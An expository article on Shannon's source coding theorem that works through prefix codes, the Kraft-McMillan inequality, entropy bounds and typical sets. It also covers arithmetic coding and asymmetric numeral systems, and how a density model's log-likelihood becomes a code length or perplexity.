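# Shannon's source coding theorem and the link between code length and log-probability in density models

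## What codes, probabilities and densities are

Shannon's source coding theorem sets a limit on lossless compression, which means storing data in fewer bits while still being able to restore the original exactly. A good code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, and no code that a receiver can decode unambiguously does better on average. Machine-learning researchers rely on this rule when they report a probabilistic model's performance in bits. Some also argue from it that models must give simple data high probability.

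### Shannon's problem

The source coding theorem comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1948. Shannon described the "fundamental problem" of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He acknowledged that messages often refer to things in the world, but he set meaning aside because an engineer needs to know only that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. The equipment has to work for every message in the set, because its designer does not know which one will be selected.

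Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had worked on related questions in the 1920s, and Hartley had already proposed the logarithm of the number of possible messages as a measure of information. Shannon added the effect of noise on the line and the savings possible when some messages are more frequent than others. Telegraph operators already made such savings by using a code in which the most common English letter, E, is a single dot, while Q, X and Z take longer sequences of dots and dashes. Shannon worked out the limit on these savings. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only patterns that stretch over about eight letters or fewer, which means that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes.

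### Codes that a receiver can decode

A *source* is anything that produces a sequence of symbols from a finite list, the *alphabet*. Shannon treated it as a random process, so each symbol has a probability. A *symbol* can be a letter, the brightness of one pixel, or a whole image, though the alphabet is then very large. A *code* assigns each symbol a string of 0s and 1s, its *codeword*, and the encoder writes the codewords one after another with nothing in between.

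Without gaps between codewords, a message can be ambiguous. In the code A = 0, B = 1, C = 01, all three codewords differ, so a receiver who knows that exactly one symbol is coming can always identify it. But in a longer message, the receiver cannot tell whether 01 means C or A followed by B, and 0101 has four readings (CC, CAB, ABC and ABAB). Morse code has the same problem. E is one dot and S is three, so only the pauses between letters distinguish "eee" from "s" (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022, *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*). These pauses act as an extra symbol, which a file made only of 0s and 1s cannot contain.

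A code is *uniquely decodable* if there is only one way to split any string of concatenated codewords back into symbols. The easiest way to get this property is to use a *prefix code*, in which no codeword begins another. The failing code breaks that rule, since the codeword for C starts with the codeword for A. Changing it to A = 0, B = 10, C = 11 fixes the problem. After a 0 the decoder outputs A, and after a 1 it reads one more bit and outputs B or C. However, B now takes two bits instead of one. A uniquely decodable code can have only a limited number of short codewords, and the proof of the theorem in the next section depends on the exact limit.

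Some uniquely decodable codes are not prefix codes. *Source Coding and Lossless Compression* (Chandak, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example A = 0, B = 01. After reading a 0, a decoder must look at the next bit before it can output anything. But for every uniquely decodable code there is a prefix code with the same codeword lengths, so the shortest possible average length can be found among prefix codes.

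### A source with four symbols

The running example is a source that produces the symbols a, b, c and d with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the symbols before it. Shannon used it as an illustration in 1948, and Chandak still teaches with it.

| Symbol | Probability p | −log₂ p | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
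| c | 1/8 | 3 | 110 | 3 |
| d | 1/8 | 3 | 111 | 3 |

A *fixed-length code* would use 00, 01, 10 and 11, at 2 bits per symbol whatever the source produces. The code in the table has an average length of

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

Over a thousand symbols, that comes to about 1,750 bits on average instead of 2,000, but some messages get longer. The string 01101101110 can be split into codewords in only one way, as 0, 110, 110, 111, 0, which is the message a c c d a. It is 11 bits long, and the fixed-length code would have needed 10. The table's code shortens the codeword for a but lengthens those for c and d, and three of the five symbols in this message are c or d.

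The third column gives each outcome's *ideal code length*, −log₂ p, where p is the outcome's probability under some stated distribution. An outcome with probability 1 has ideal code length zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their ideal code lengths add, just as the lengths of two codewords add when one writes them side by side. Chandak calls this quantity "surprise" and notes that, up to a constant factor, it is the only continuous, decreasing function of p that adds in this way.

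Every probability in the table is a power of 1/2, so the ideal code lengths are whole numbers and the actual codewords match them exactly. This doesn't hold for all probabilities. An outcome of probability 0.8 has an ideal code length of about 0.32 bits, but a codeword must have a whole number of bits. It is therefore useful to distinguish the code length L(x), which is the number of bits a particular code uses for x, from the ideal code length, which can be calculated from a probability without building a code.

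*Entropy* is the average ideal code length when the outcomes come from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. For a distribution P,

H(P) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)),

where the sum runs over all the symbols. For the four-symbol source this is the calculation already done above, and the entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. By Shannon's theorem no uniquely decodable code can have a lower average than that, which makes the code in the table as good as any. A source that always produces the same symbol has entropy zero. At the other extreme, four equally likely symbols have an entropy of 2 bits, and then the fixed-length code is already the best one. Lopsided sources sit near the bottom of the range: a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits per toss.

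The formula depends only on the symbols' probabilities, not on what the symbols represent. If a stands for the full text of a novel and d for a blank page, the novel still gets the one-bit codeword.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives *bits*, a term Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. Base e gives what Shannon called natural units and later writers call *nats*. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, so the entropy of the four-symbol source is 1.75 bits or 1.213 nats. Machine-learning software mostly uses natural logarithms, so a reported loss of 2.08 per symbol is usually in nats and equals about 3 bits. Reading that figure as bits understates the code length by about 31%.

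### Models and their log-likelihoods

The probabilities of the four-symbol source were given, but those of real data are unknown. Photographs or English sentences presumably come from some *true distribution*, P, but nobody can write it down, and researchers have only a finite sample. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which is to take a neural network whose adjustable parameters define a distribution and tune them on the sample until that distribution is as close as possible to P. The resulting distribution is the *model*, Q.

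The *log-likelihood* of a data point x is log Q(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For independent data points, the log-likelihoods add. In maximum-likelihood training, the standard method, an optimizer changes the model's parameters to raise the average log-likelihood of the sample. For discrete data, the negative log-likelihood in base 2, −log₂ Q(x), is the ideal code length of x under Q, so raising the average log-likelihood of a sample is the same as shortening its ideal code under the model.

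P and Q are easy to confuse, and the confusion does damage. Suppose someone fits a bad model to the four-symbol source and gets the probabilities in reverse: Q gives a and b 1/8 each, c 1/4 and d 1/2. The ideal code lengths under Q are 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits. The data still come from P, however, so half of the symbols are a's at 3 bits apiece, and the average works out at

(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 3) + (1/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 1) = 2.625 bits.

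That is worse than ignoring the statistics and using 2 bits for every symbol. The problem can't be detected from Q alone. Q's entropy is 1.75 bits, the same as P's, because it contains the same four probabilities in a different order. Under Q, d has the highest log-likelihood of the four symbols, although it occurs only one time in eight. A log-likelihood describes the model, and it applies to the true distribution only to the extent that the model is accurate.

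Careful writers also confuse the data distribution with the model's distribution. When Lai and colleagues introduce one family of models, they write an equation that sets the data distribution equal to the model's probabilities, which is true only for a perfect model. Most readers will see what they mean, but in an argument about what high likelihood implies, the same shorthand can hide the assumption that the two are equal, which needs defending.

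A model also assigns log-likelihoods to data unrelated to P. For example, a model trained on photographs of animals assigns a log-likelihood to photographs of house numbers. R denotes such a data set. A good fit to P guarantees little about the log-likelihoods that Q assigns to R, and several disputes in later sections concern these log-likelihoods.

### Densities and density models

Many models treat data as continuous. They allow a pixel's brightness to be any real number, although a stored image file has only the integers from 0 to 255. A continuous variable has probability zero of taking any one exact value, so the model gives a *density* instead of a probability. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume (Chen, 2026, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*). For example, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has density 1 on that interval.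 Doubling the number spreads the same total probability over an interval twice as wide, so the density drops to 1/2.

Squeezing the interval has the opposite effect. If the number is uniformly distributed over an interval a quarter of a unit wide, its density there is 4. The base-2 log-likelihood is then +2, and the formula for ideal code length gives −2 bits, but no codeword can have a negative length. A log-density therefore becomes a code length only once we choose how finely to record the value. A later section does that conversion. Lai and colleagues, following common practice, write p for both probabilities and densities and leave the reader to tell from context which is meant.

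A *density model* gives each possible data point a density. Researchers often also use the name for models that give probabilities to discrete data. Three types come up repeatedly below.

An *autoregressive model* orders the parts of a data point, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, and predicts each part from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of the data point is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its parts, each given the parts before it. Virtually all large language models are autoregressive, according to *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025).

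A *normalizing flow* reshapes a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions, through a chain of reversible transformations. It computes the exact density of an image by running the chain backwards and correcting for how much each step stretches or squeezes space.

A *diffusion model* learns to reverse a process that turns data points into random noise step by step. Training usually uses a lower bound on the log-likelihood rather than its exact value, though *Generative Models* (2026) still classes diffusion models as likelihood-based. A lower bound on log-likelihood is an upper bound on ideal code length, so the true code length may be shorter than the one a researcher reports.

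Some image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, have no usable likelihood. These networks are trained to produce data that a second network misclassifies as real. Yang and colleagues exclude them from their account of lossless compression. It is hard to extract probabilities from them, and many real data points would probably get a probability of zero, for which no finite code length exists.

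If a model supplies a likelihood, we can read it as a code length, so a high likelihood means a short code. Does a high likelihood also mean that the data are simple?

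## Proving that entropy limits the average code length

Before we can judge whether short codes belong to simple data, we need to know exactly what Shannon's theorem guarantees. It is a theorem about averages. Let P be a distribution over a finite alphabet, and let L_min be the smallest average codeword length that any uniquely decodable code achieves when the symbols come from P. Then

H(P) ≤ L_min < H(P) + 1.

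By the left half of the inequality, the average code length cannot be less than the entropy. Individual codewords can be shorter than the entropy, as the codeword for a is in the four-symbol code. By the right half, there is always a code whose average length exceeds the entropy by less than one bit. Gallager (2006), in *Coding for Discrete Sources*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, adds that the average can equal the entropy only if every probability is a power of 1/2, as in the four-symbol example.

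The proof begins with a limit on codeword lengths that has nothing to do with probability.

### A fixed budget for codewords

For every uniquely decodable code, the codeword lengths satisfy

Z = Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the alphabet. Lecture notes from the University of Nottingham (2006) credit the result for prefix codes to L. G. Kraft's 1949 dissertation at MIT, and the extension to all uniquely decodable codes to B. McMillan of Bell Labs in 1956. Hence the name Kraft–McMillan inequality.

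For prefix codes, we can prove the inequality by counting nodes in a tree whose nodes are the strings of 0s and 1s. The root is the empty string, and each node has two branches, one that appends a 0 and one that appends a 1. Let m be the length of the longest codeword. The tree has 2^m nodes at depth m, and a codeword of length L has 2^(m−L) of them below it (or is itself one of them, if L = m). Since no codeword begins another, no two codewords share any of these nodes. The counts therefore add up to at most 2^m, and dividing by 2^m gives the inequality. In the four-symbol code, m is 3 and there are eight nodes at that depth. The codeword 0 accounts for four of them, 10 for two, and 110 and 111 for one each, which makes all eight.

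Conversely, for any list of lengths with Z ≤ 1, there is a prefix code with those lengths. Gallager's construction sorts the lengths from shortest to longest and keeps a running total of 2^(−L) for the codewords already placed. Each new codeword of length L is the first L binary digits of that total after the point. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the running totals are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which in binary are 0.000, 0.100, 0.110 and 0.111. Cutting them to length gives 0, 10, 110 and 111, the same code as before.

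The inequality Z ≤ 1 guarantees that some prefix code has the given lengths, but not that every code with those lengths is decodable. The codewords 0 and 00 have Z = 3/4, but a receiver who sees 00 can't tell whether it encodes one symbol or two. The codewords 0 and 10 have the same lengths and form a prefix code.

The tree argument breaks down for codes like A = 0, B = 01, where one codeword lies below another. For these, the trick is to look at long messages. J. Karush published a short proof in 1961, which *On McMillan’s theorem* (2008) lists beside McMillan's original. The standard version of the argument goes as follows:

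1. Multiply Z by itself k times and expand the product. The result has one term for each message of k symbols, and the term is 2^(−t), where t is the total length of the encoded message.
2. Group the messages by t. Only 2^t strings of t bits exist, and under a uniquely decodable code no two messages share one. So a group contains at most 2^t messages, and its terms add up to at most 1.
3. The total length t is a whole number between 1 and k × m, so there are at most k × m groups, and Z^k ≤ k × m.

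If Z were greater than 1, the left side would grow exponentially with k while the right side grew only linearly, so the inequality would fail for a long enough message. Therefore Z is at most 1.

The ambiguous code A = 0, B = 1, C = 01 illustrates the argument. It has Z = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25 and m = 2. At k = 16, Z^k is about 35.5 and k × m is 32, so at least two different messages of 16 symbols must have the same encoding. (Much shorter pairs exist, but the proof doesn't require finding them.) The calculation uses only the codeword lengths 1, 1 and 2, so every binary code with those lengths is ambiguous.

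### Why probable symbols get the short codewords

MacKay's textbook chapter *Symbol Codes* (2003) compares the Kraft inequality to shopping with a fixed budget. The budget is 1 and a codeword of length L costs 2^(−L), so removing one bit from a codeword doubles its cost. A one-bit codeword uses half the budget, and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth.

Shortening one codeword can therefore mean lengthening others. Eight symbols with three-bit codewords use the whole budget. Shortening one codeword to two bits requires another 1/8. In an example from NYU course notes, this comes from lengthening two other codewords to four bits, which frees 1/16 each.

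Which symbols should get the cheap, long codewords? Suppose symbol i is more probable than symbol j but has the longer codeword. Swapping the two codewords costs nothing, because the same lengths are still in use, and it lowers the average length by

(p_i − p_j) × (L_i − L_j),

which is positive. A code with such a pair can't be the best one. The reversed model in the previous section would give a three bits and d one bit. Exchanging those two codewords saves (1/2 − 1/8) × (3 − 1) = 0.75 bits per symbol and brings the average down from 2.625 to 1.875 bits.

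The exchange argument settles the order of the lengths but not their values. To find those, pretend for a moment that a length can be any real number. Shortening the codeword for x by a tiny amount δ saves P(x) × δ bits on average and costs ln 2 × 2^(−L(x)) × δ of the budget. In the best allocation, the saving per unit of budget must be equal for all symbols, since otherwise the designer could gain by moving some budget from one symbol to another. So 2^(−L(x)) is proportional to P(x). The best code also spends the entire budget, so both quantities sum to 1 and must be equal:

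2^(−L(x)) = P(x), or L(x) = −log₂ P(x).

The average code length is smallest when each symbol's share of the budget equals its probability. Gallager gets the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. *Source Coding and Kraft Inequality*, by Xie, applies the result to a race between eight horses. The favourite wins half the time and gets a one-bit codeword, while four horses with a 1/64 chance each get six-bit codewords. The average codeword length is 2 bits, compared with 3 for a fixed-length code.

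### The lower bound

The budget also works in the other direction. Take any uniquely decodable code, however its designer arrived at it, and define

Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)) / Z.

These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. If the code satisfies the Kraft inequality with equality, Z is 1 and every codeword has exactly its ideal code length under Q. In MacKay's example of a code for the letters of English, q has a nine-bit codeword, which corresponds to a probability of 1/512, or about 0.002. Its frequency in his table is 0.0008. The codeword for e has four bits, which corresponds to 0.0625, and its frequency is 0.0913. The mismatches come from rounding to whole bits and add little to the average length, which is 4.15 bits per letter against an entropy of 4.11.

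With Q in hand, the lower bound takes a few lines. Rearranging the definition gives L(x) = −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/Z). Averaging over P and subtracting the entropy gives

average length − H(P) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) + log₂(1/Z).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which a later section uses as the price of coding with the wrong model. The second term is at least zero by the Kraft–McMillan inequality. That leaves the divergence, and here the proof uses the fact that ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u. Applied to u = Q(x)/P(x), it gives

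−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ log₂ e × Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) = log₂ e × (Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x)) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the symbols that P can produce. So the divergence is never negative, and neither is the gap between the average length and the entropy.

The formula also splits a code's excess length over the entropy into two parts. The codewords 0, 01, 011 and 0111 are uniquely decodable, because each contains a single 0, at its start. On the four-symbol source they average 1.875 bits, which is 0.125 above the entropy. Their Z is 15/16, and this shortfall from 1 accounts for log₂(16/15), or about 0.093 bits. The other 0.032 bits are divergence, because the probabilities implied by the lengths differ slightly from the source's.

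A code can average fewer bits than the entropy if it isn't uniquely decodable. Slides from Binghamton University give an example for the same source, with the codewords 0, 1, 00 and 11. This code averages 1.25 bits, half a bit below the entropy, but its Z is 1.5, and a uniquely decodable code can't have a Z above 1.

In *One Part of Shannon's Source Coding Theorem*, Hibon (2026) proves McMillan's inequality and the lower bound in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. The proof closely follows the textbook argument, including the bound on Z^k and the divergence. The document leaves out the other half of the theorem, that codes with an average length close to the entropy exist.

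### The upper bound, and why blocks close the gap

That other half is easier. The ideal lengths −log₂ P(x) are usually not whole numbers, so round each one up:

L(x) = ⌈−log₂ P(x)⌉.

Rounding each ideal length −log₂ P(x) up to a whole number ℓ(x) ensures that 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ P(x). These terms sum to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality a prefix code with these lengths exists. Every codeword is less than one bit longer than its ideal length, so the average length is less than H(P) + 1.

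One bit of overhead can be a lot. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. Heads has an ideal code length of 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits, so the entropy is

(0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) = 0.469 bits.

Rounding up gives lengths of 1 and 4 bits and an average of 1.3 bits, which is longer than necessary because the codewords 0 and 1 use only 1 bit each. Even 1 bit is more than twice the entropy, but no code for single flips does better, since a uniquely decodable code can't have a codeword shorter than 1 bit.

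The way out is to give codewords to pairs of flips.

| Pair | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 | 2 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 | 3 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 | 3 |

The average length is 0.81 + 0.18 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 bits per flip. The one-bit codeword 0 now encodes two heads.

Longer blocks bring the average code length per flip even closer to the entropy. Because the flips are independent, a block of n flips has entropy n × H(P). Treating the block as a single symbol, the theorem shows that the best code averages less than n × H(P) + 1 bits per block, or less than H(P) + 1/n bits per flip. The excess per flip is below 1/n because lengths are rounded to whole bits once per block instead of once per flip.

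| Flips per block | Codewords needed | Best average, bits per flip | Upper bound H(P) + 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.469 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.493 | 0.719 |

Huffman's algorithm builds a prefix code with the shortest possible average length by repeatedly merging the two least probable outcomes. David Huffman found it in 1950 while writing a term paper at MIT. Gallager recalls that people had expected the problem to be hard.

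The number of codewords doubles with each flip added to a block, so a block of 100 flips would need more than 10^30 of them. This makes long blocks impractical for very lopsided sources. If tails comes up once in a million flips, the entropy is about 0.00002 bits per flip, and only enormous blocks bring the average code length per flip close to that. For such sources, Gallager recommends recording the number of heads between one tails and the next instead. Arithmetic coding, described in the next section, gets the benefit of long blocks without listing the codewords.

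Blocks can also exploit dependence between symbols. In an example from Gallager, 0 and 1 are equally common overall, so a code based only on their frequencies uses 1 bit per symbol. But after two identical symbols, the next symbol is the same with probability 0.9, and after two different ones, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Given the two previous symbols, the entropy of the next one averages only 0.558 bits, and codes for long enough blocks can get arbitrarily close to that rate. Images and text have much more dependence than this. When a whole image counts as one symbol, its ideal code length is typically thousands of bits, so the extra bit in the theorem hardly matters.

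### Beating the entropy with one-shot codes

The lower bound depends on unique decodability. Without it, a code can have an average length below the entropy and still be usable, as long as the receiver gets only one symbol and knows where its codeword ends.

For the four-symbol source, let the codeword for a be the empty string, and let b, c and d have 0, 1 and 00. The average length is

(1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 2) = 0.625 bits,

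little more than a third of the entropy. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. The receiver learns something from the length of the codeword as well as from its bits, and the count of 0.625 leaves that out. In a stream of symbols, the code would have to convey each length somehow, and the saving would disappear.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Variable-length Lossless Compression* calculates how far the average length of a one-shot code can fall below the entropy. The best one-shot code ranks the outcomes from most to least probable and gives the i-th one a codeword of ⌊log₂ i⌋ bits (log₂ i rounded down). Its average length is never above the entropy, because the i-th most probable outcome has probability at most 1/i and so an ideal code length of at least log₂ i. The average is below the entropy by at most log₂(e × (H + 1)) bits, where H is the entropy of the whole message, and this limit grows very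 slowly. For a source with three symbols of probability 0.445, 0.445 and 0.11, a message of 20 symbols has an entropy of 27.8 bits and the one-shot code averages 24.3 bits, a saving of about 13%. For 500 symbols, the figures are 695.0 and 689.2 bits, a saving of under 1%.

One-shot codes therefore matter for short messages but make almost no difference for long ones. If small files seem to have been compressed below their entropy, the computer may be storing their lengths somewhere else.

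### What holds for a single outcome

The theorem does not limit the length of individual codewords. A code can give any symbol a one-bit codeword, however improbable the symbol is, though the other symbols may then need longer codewords. Sometimes this is even optimal. Gallager considers a source with two symbols, one of which has probability 2^(−20). The ideal code length for that symbol is 20 bits, but the best code uses the codewords 0 and 1, so its codeword is 19 bits shorter than the ideal length.

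Such luck has to be rare. For any prefix code and any s > 0, if x comes from P, the probability that L(x) is shorter than −log₂ P(x) by s bits or more is at most 2^(−s). *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of Drmota and Szpankowski's textbook *Analytic Information Theory*, credits this result to Barron in 1985. The proof needs only the budget. An outcome beats its ideal length by s bits or more exactly when P(x) ≤ 2^(−s) × 2^(−L(x)). Adding up the probabilities of all such outcomes gives

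Σ P(x) ≤ 2^(−s) × Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 2^(−s).

In Gallager's example, the code beats the ideal length by 19 bits with probability 2^(−20), and the bound allows 2^(−19).

This makes −log₂ P(x) meaningful for individual data points, provided that the designer fixes the code before seeing x and that x comes from P. The first condition is needed because anybody can write a code afterwards that gives x one bit. If a code fixed in advance saves 30 bits on the ideal length under P, then either something with a probability of less than one in a billion has happened or x came from some other distribution. There is no limit on how far a bad code can exceed the ideal length for any outcome.

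### The most probable string is not a typical one

Nearly all long messages from a source have about the same ideal code length. The entropy of 100 tosses of the 0.9 coin is 46.9 bits. In *The Source Coding Theorem*, MacKay (2003) printed fifteen random strings from an equivalent source, and their ideal code lengths ranged from 37.3 to 65.9 bits.

The most probable string is 100 heads in a row. Its ideal code length is 100 × 0.152 = 15.2 bits, about a third of the code length of the sampled strings. It rarely occurs, because its probability is about 1 in 38,000. A particular string with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such strings, and their total probability is about 13%.

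The *typical set* makes this precise. For a source that produces independent symbols, it contains every string of n symbols whose ideal code length per symbol lies within some small distance ε of the entropy:

| −(1/n) × log₂ P(x) − H(P) | < ε.

A symbol's ideal code length has expected value H(P), so by the law of large numbers the average over a long string is very probably close to H(P). For any fixed ε, the probability of the typical set therefore approaches 1 as n grows.

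MacKay uses ε = 0.29 for the 100 flips, so the typical set consists of the strings with 1 to 19 tails, whose ideal code lengths are between about 18 and 76 bits. Together, these strings have about 99.8% of the probability. The set excludes the all-heads string, which is just below the lower limit, and the all-tails string, which is far above the upper limit at 332.1 bits.

Typical strings are alike only in their ideal code length per symbol, and the range of these lengths is narrow only when n is large and ε is small. In the set just described, a string with one tail is more than 10^17 times as probable as a string with 19. MacKay warns against taking literally the statement, often found in textbooks, that there are about 2^(n × H(P)) typical strings and that they are roughly equally probable.

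The typical set also gives a second proof of the source coding theorem, close to Shannon's own. There are fewer than 2^(n × (H(P) + ε)) typical strings, so an encoder can number them and send the number, using about n × (H(P) + ε) bits. If it drops all the other strings, it fails very rarely. Gallager proves that with fixed-length codewords even slightly below H(P) bits per symbol, the probability of failure approaches 1 as the blocks get longer. He extends the result to any encoder and decoder, provided that the decoder never revises a decision. Under that condition, the probability of using noticeably fewer than H(P) bits per symbol approaches zero as the message gets longer.

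## Turning a model's probabilities into a code and reporting its length

The proof of Shannon's theorem brings the average code length per symbol close to the entropy by coding long blocks of symbols, but this requires a list of codewords too long to be practical. Real compressors mainly use Huffman coding, arithmetic coding or asymmetric numeral systems instead. The choice of method matters most when a model is nearly certain of what comes next, as language models often are.

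### Where Huffman coding falls short

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, runs of spaces) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives 0.9 to the token that comes next, a codeword for that token uses more bits than necessary, as with the 0.9 coin, because every codeword needs at least one bit. A thousand such tokens would take at least 1,000 bits instead of 152.

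The probabilities also change after every token, so the encoder and decoder would both have to build a new Huffman tree each time, over a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Huffman coding suits sources with fixed probabilities and no dominant symbol. When the probabilities are fixed, the encoder builds the codewords once, and decoding is little more than looking them up.

### Arithmetic coding on the message "bad"

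Arithmetic coding finds a codeword for the whole message without listing the codewords of any other message. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the symbols in proportion to their probabilities. For the four-symbol source, a gets [0, 1/2), b gets [1/2, 3/4), c gets [3/4, 7/8) and d gets [7/8, 1). The encoder keeps the first symbol's interval, divides it in the same proportions, keeps the second symbol's part, and repeats this until the message ends.

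| Symbol | Interval after this symbol | Width | Bits settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | [1/2, 3/4) | 1/4 | 10 |
| a | [1/2, 5/8) | 1/8 | 100 |
| d | [39/64, 40/64) | 1/64 | 100111 |

Every number in the last interval begins 0.100111 in binary, so those six bits identify the interval. Each symbol multiplies the width by its probability, so the final width equals the probability of the whole message. Each halving of the width adds one bit. The total here is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, the sum of the three ideal code lengths. The output matches the codewords 10, 0 and 111 from the original table because all the probabilities are powers of 1/2.

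The decoder reads the bits as 39/64, or 0.609375. That number lies in b's interval, so the first symbol is b. It is 0.4375 of the way through b's interval, which falls in a's share, so the second symbol is a. It is 0.875 of the way through a's share, which is the lower end of d's, so the third symbol is d. The decoder could go on extracting a's forever, so it also needs the length of the message or a special symbol that marks the end.

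With other probabilities, the final interval rarely lines up so neatly with the binary digits. But an interval of width w always contains every number that starts with some particular string of ⌈log₂(1/w)⌉ + 1 bits. The code for a whole message is therefore less than two bits longer than the ideal, however many symbols the message has. Ten flips of the 0.9 coin with one tails have an ideal code length of 4.69 bits. Arithmetic coding needs at most 6 bits for them, while coding each flip separately takes 10.

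Exact arithmetic coding requires fractions with as many digits as the compressed file. Practical coders instead write out each leading bit as soon as both ends of the interval share it, then rescale the remaining interval. They also round the probabilities to whole-number counts. Rounding makes the code slightly longer, and it must never reduce a possible symbol's count to zero, because the encoder could not then encode that symbol.

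### Asymmetric numeral systems

Jarek Duda introduced asymmetric numeral systems (ANS) in 2009. They store the message in one whole number, the *state*. Let M be the total of the counts, f the count of the symbol to be added, and c the sum of the counts of the symbols listed before it. The encoder replaces the state s with

M × ⌊s/f⌋ + c + (s mod f),

where s mod f is the remainder after dividing s by f. This makes the state about M/f times as large. Since f/M is the symbol's probability, the state grows by about −log₂ p bits.

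The decoder recovers the last encoded symbol first, so the encoder works backwards through "bad". For the four-symbol source, M is 8 and the counts are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Starting from a state of 1, adding d gives 15, adding a gives 27, and adding b gives 109. The state has grown from one binary digit to seven (1101101), an increase of six bits again. The decoder divides 109 by 8 and gets a remainder of 5. Remainders 4 and 5 belong to b, so the first symbol is b. Reversing the formula gives 27, whose remainder of 3 belongs to a, and reversing it again gives 15, whose remainder of 7 belongs to d.

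| Method | What it needs | Overhead above the ideal code length | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | A full table of codewords, built in advance | Less than 1 bit per symbol on average | Fixed probabilities, none of them close to 1 |
| Arithmetic | The probabilities at each step, in reading order | Less than 2 bits per message, plus rounding | Probabilities that change with every symbol |
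| ANS | Whole-number counts, and the complete message before encoding starts | The final state, often 32 or 64 bits, plus rounding | Fast decoding, especially with fixed probabilities |

### Coding text with a language model

An autoregressive model works well with arithmetic coding because it produces its probabilities in reading order. The encoder and decoder each have a copy of the model and start with the same empty context.

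1. The encoder runs the model on the context and divides the current interval among all possible next tokens.
2. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token, adds that token to the context, and repeats.
3. The decoder runs its own copy on the same context, checks which token's part contains the encoded number, outputs that token and adds it to its context.

The widths multiply, so the code lengths add:

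L(x) < Σ −log₂ Q(next token | past tokens) + 2.

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01, their ideal code lengths are 1, 0.15 and 6.64 bits, or about 7.8 bits in total. Arithmetic coding encodes the text in at most 9 bits, most of which are due to the badly predicted third token. Asymmetric numeral systems (ANS) can also encode it if the encoder first runs the model over the whole text, stores the probabilities, and then encodes from the last token to the first.

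The sum leaves out the model itself, which the receiver must already have and which may be far larger than the text. The next section discusses whether to include the model's length in the total.

Both copies of the model must also compute exactly the same probabilities. Suppose the decoder's copy gives c a probability of 0.1251 instead of 0.125, and d correspondingly less. The boundary between c and d moves from 0.875 to 0.8751. The last step of decoding "bad" lands on 0.875, which now falls in c's part, and the decoder outputs "bac". In a longer text, the wrong symbol would enter the decoder's context, so the two copies would make different predictions and the rest of the output would probably be garbage.

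Such mismatches happen easily. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On graphics processors, the order may depend on the hardware, the software version or the number of texts processed at once. Rounding the final probabilities makes mismatches rarer but doesn't rule them out, since two nearly equal values can still round to different numbers. A dependable compressor needs whole-number arithmetic or some other guarantee of identical results. Researchers who only want the code length can avoid the problem by adding up the ideal code lengths, since an exact arithmetic coder would add less than two bits to the total.

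### Nats, bits, bytes and perplexity

Researchers usually divide that sum by the number of tokens. The company ZeroEntropy notes that this average can be expressed as nats per token, bits per token or perplexity. *Perplexity* is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain on average. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token, or 2.08 nats.

| To get | From | Calculation |
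|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | Nats per token | Divide by ln 2, about 0.693 |
| Perplexity | Nats per token, n | eⁿ |
| Perplexity | Bits per token, b | 2ᵇ |
| Bits per byte | Bits per token | Multiply by the number of tokens, divide by the number of bytes |

The correct way to combine perplexities is to average their logarithms and then convert back. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 have perplexities of 2 and 8. Their code lengths are 1 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so their combined perplexity is 4, rather than the 5 that averaging the perplexities would give. For images, researchers divide the total code length by the number of pixel values instead of tokens, which gives bits per dimension, covered in a later section.

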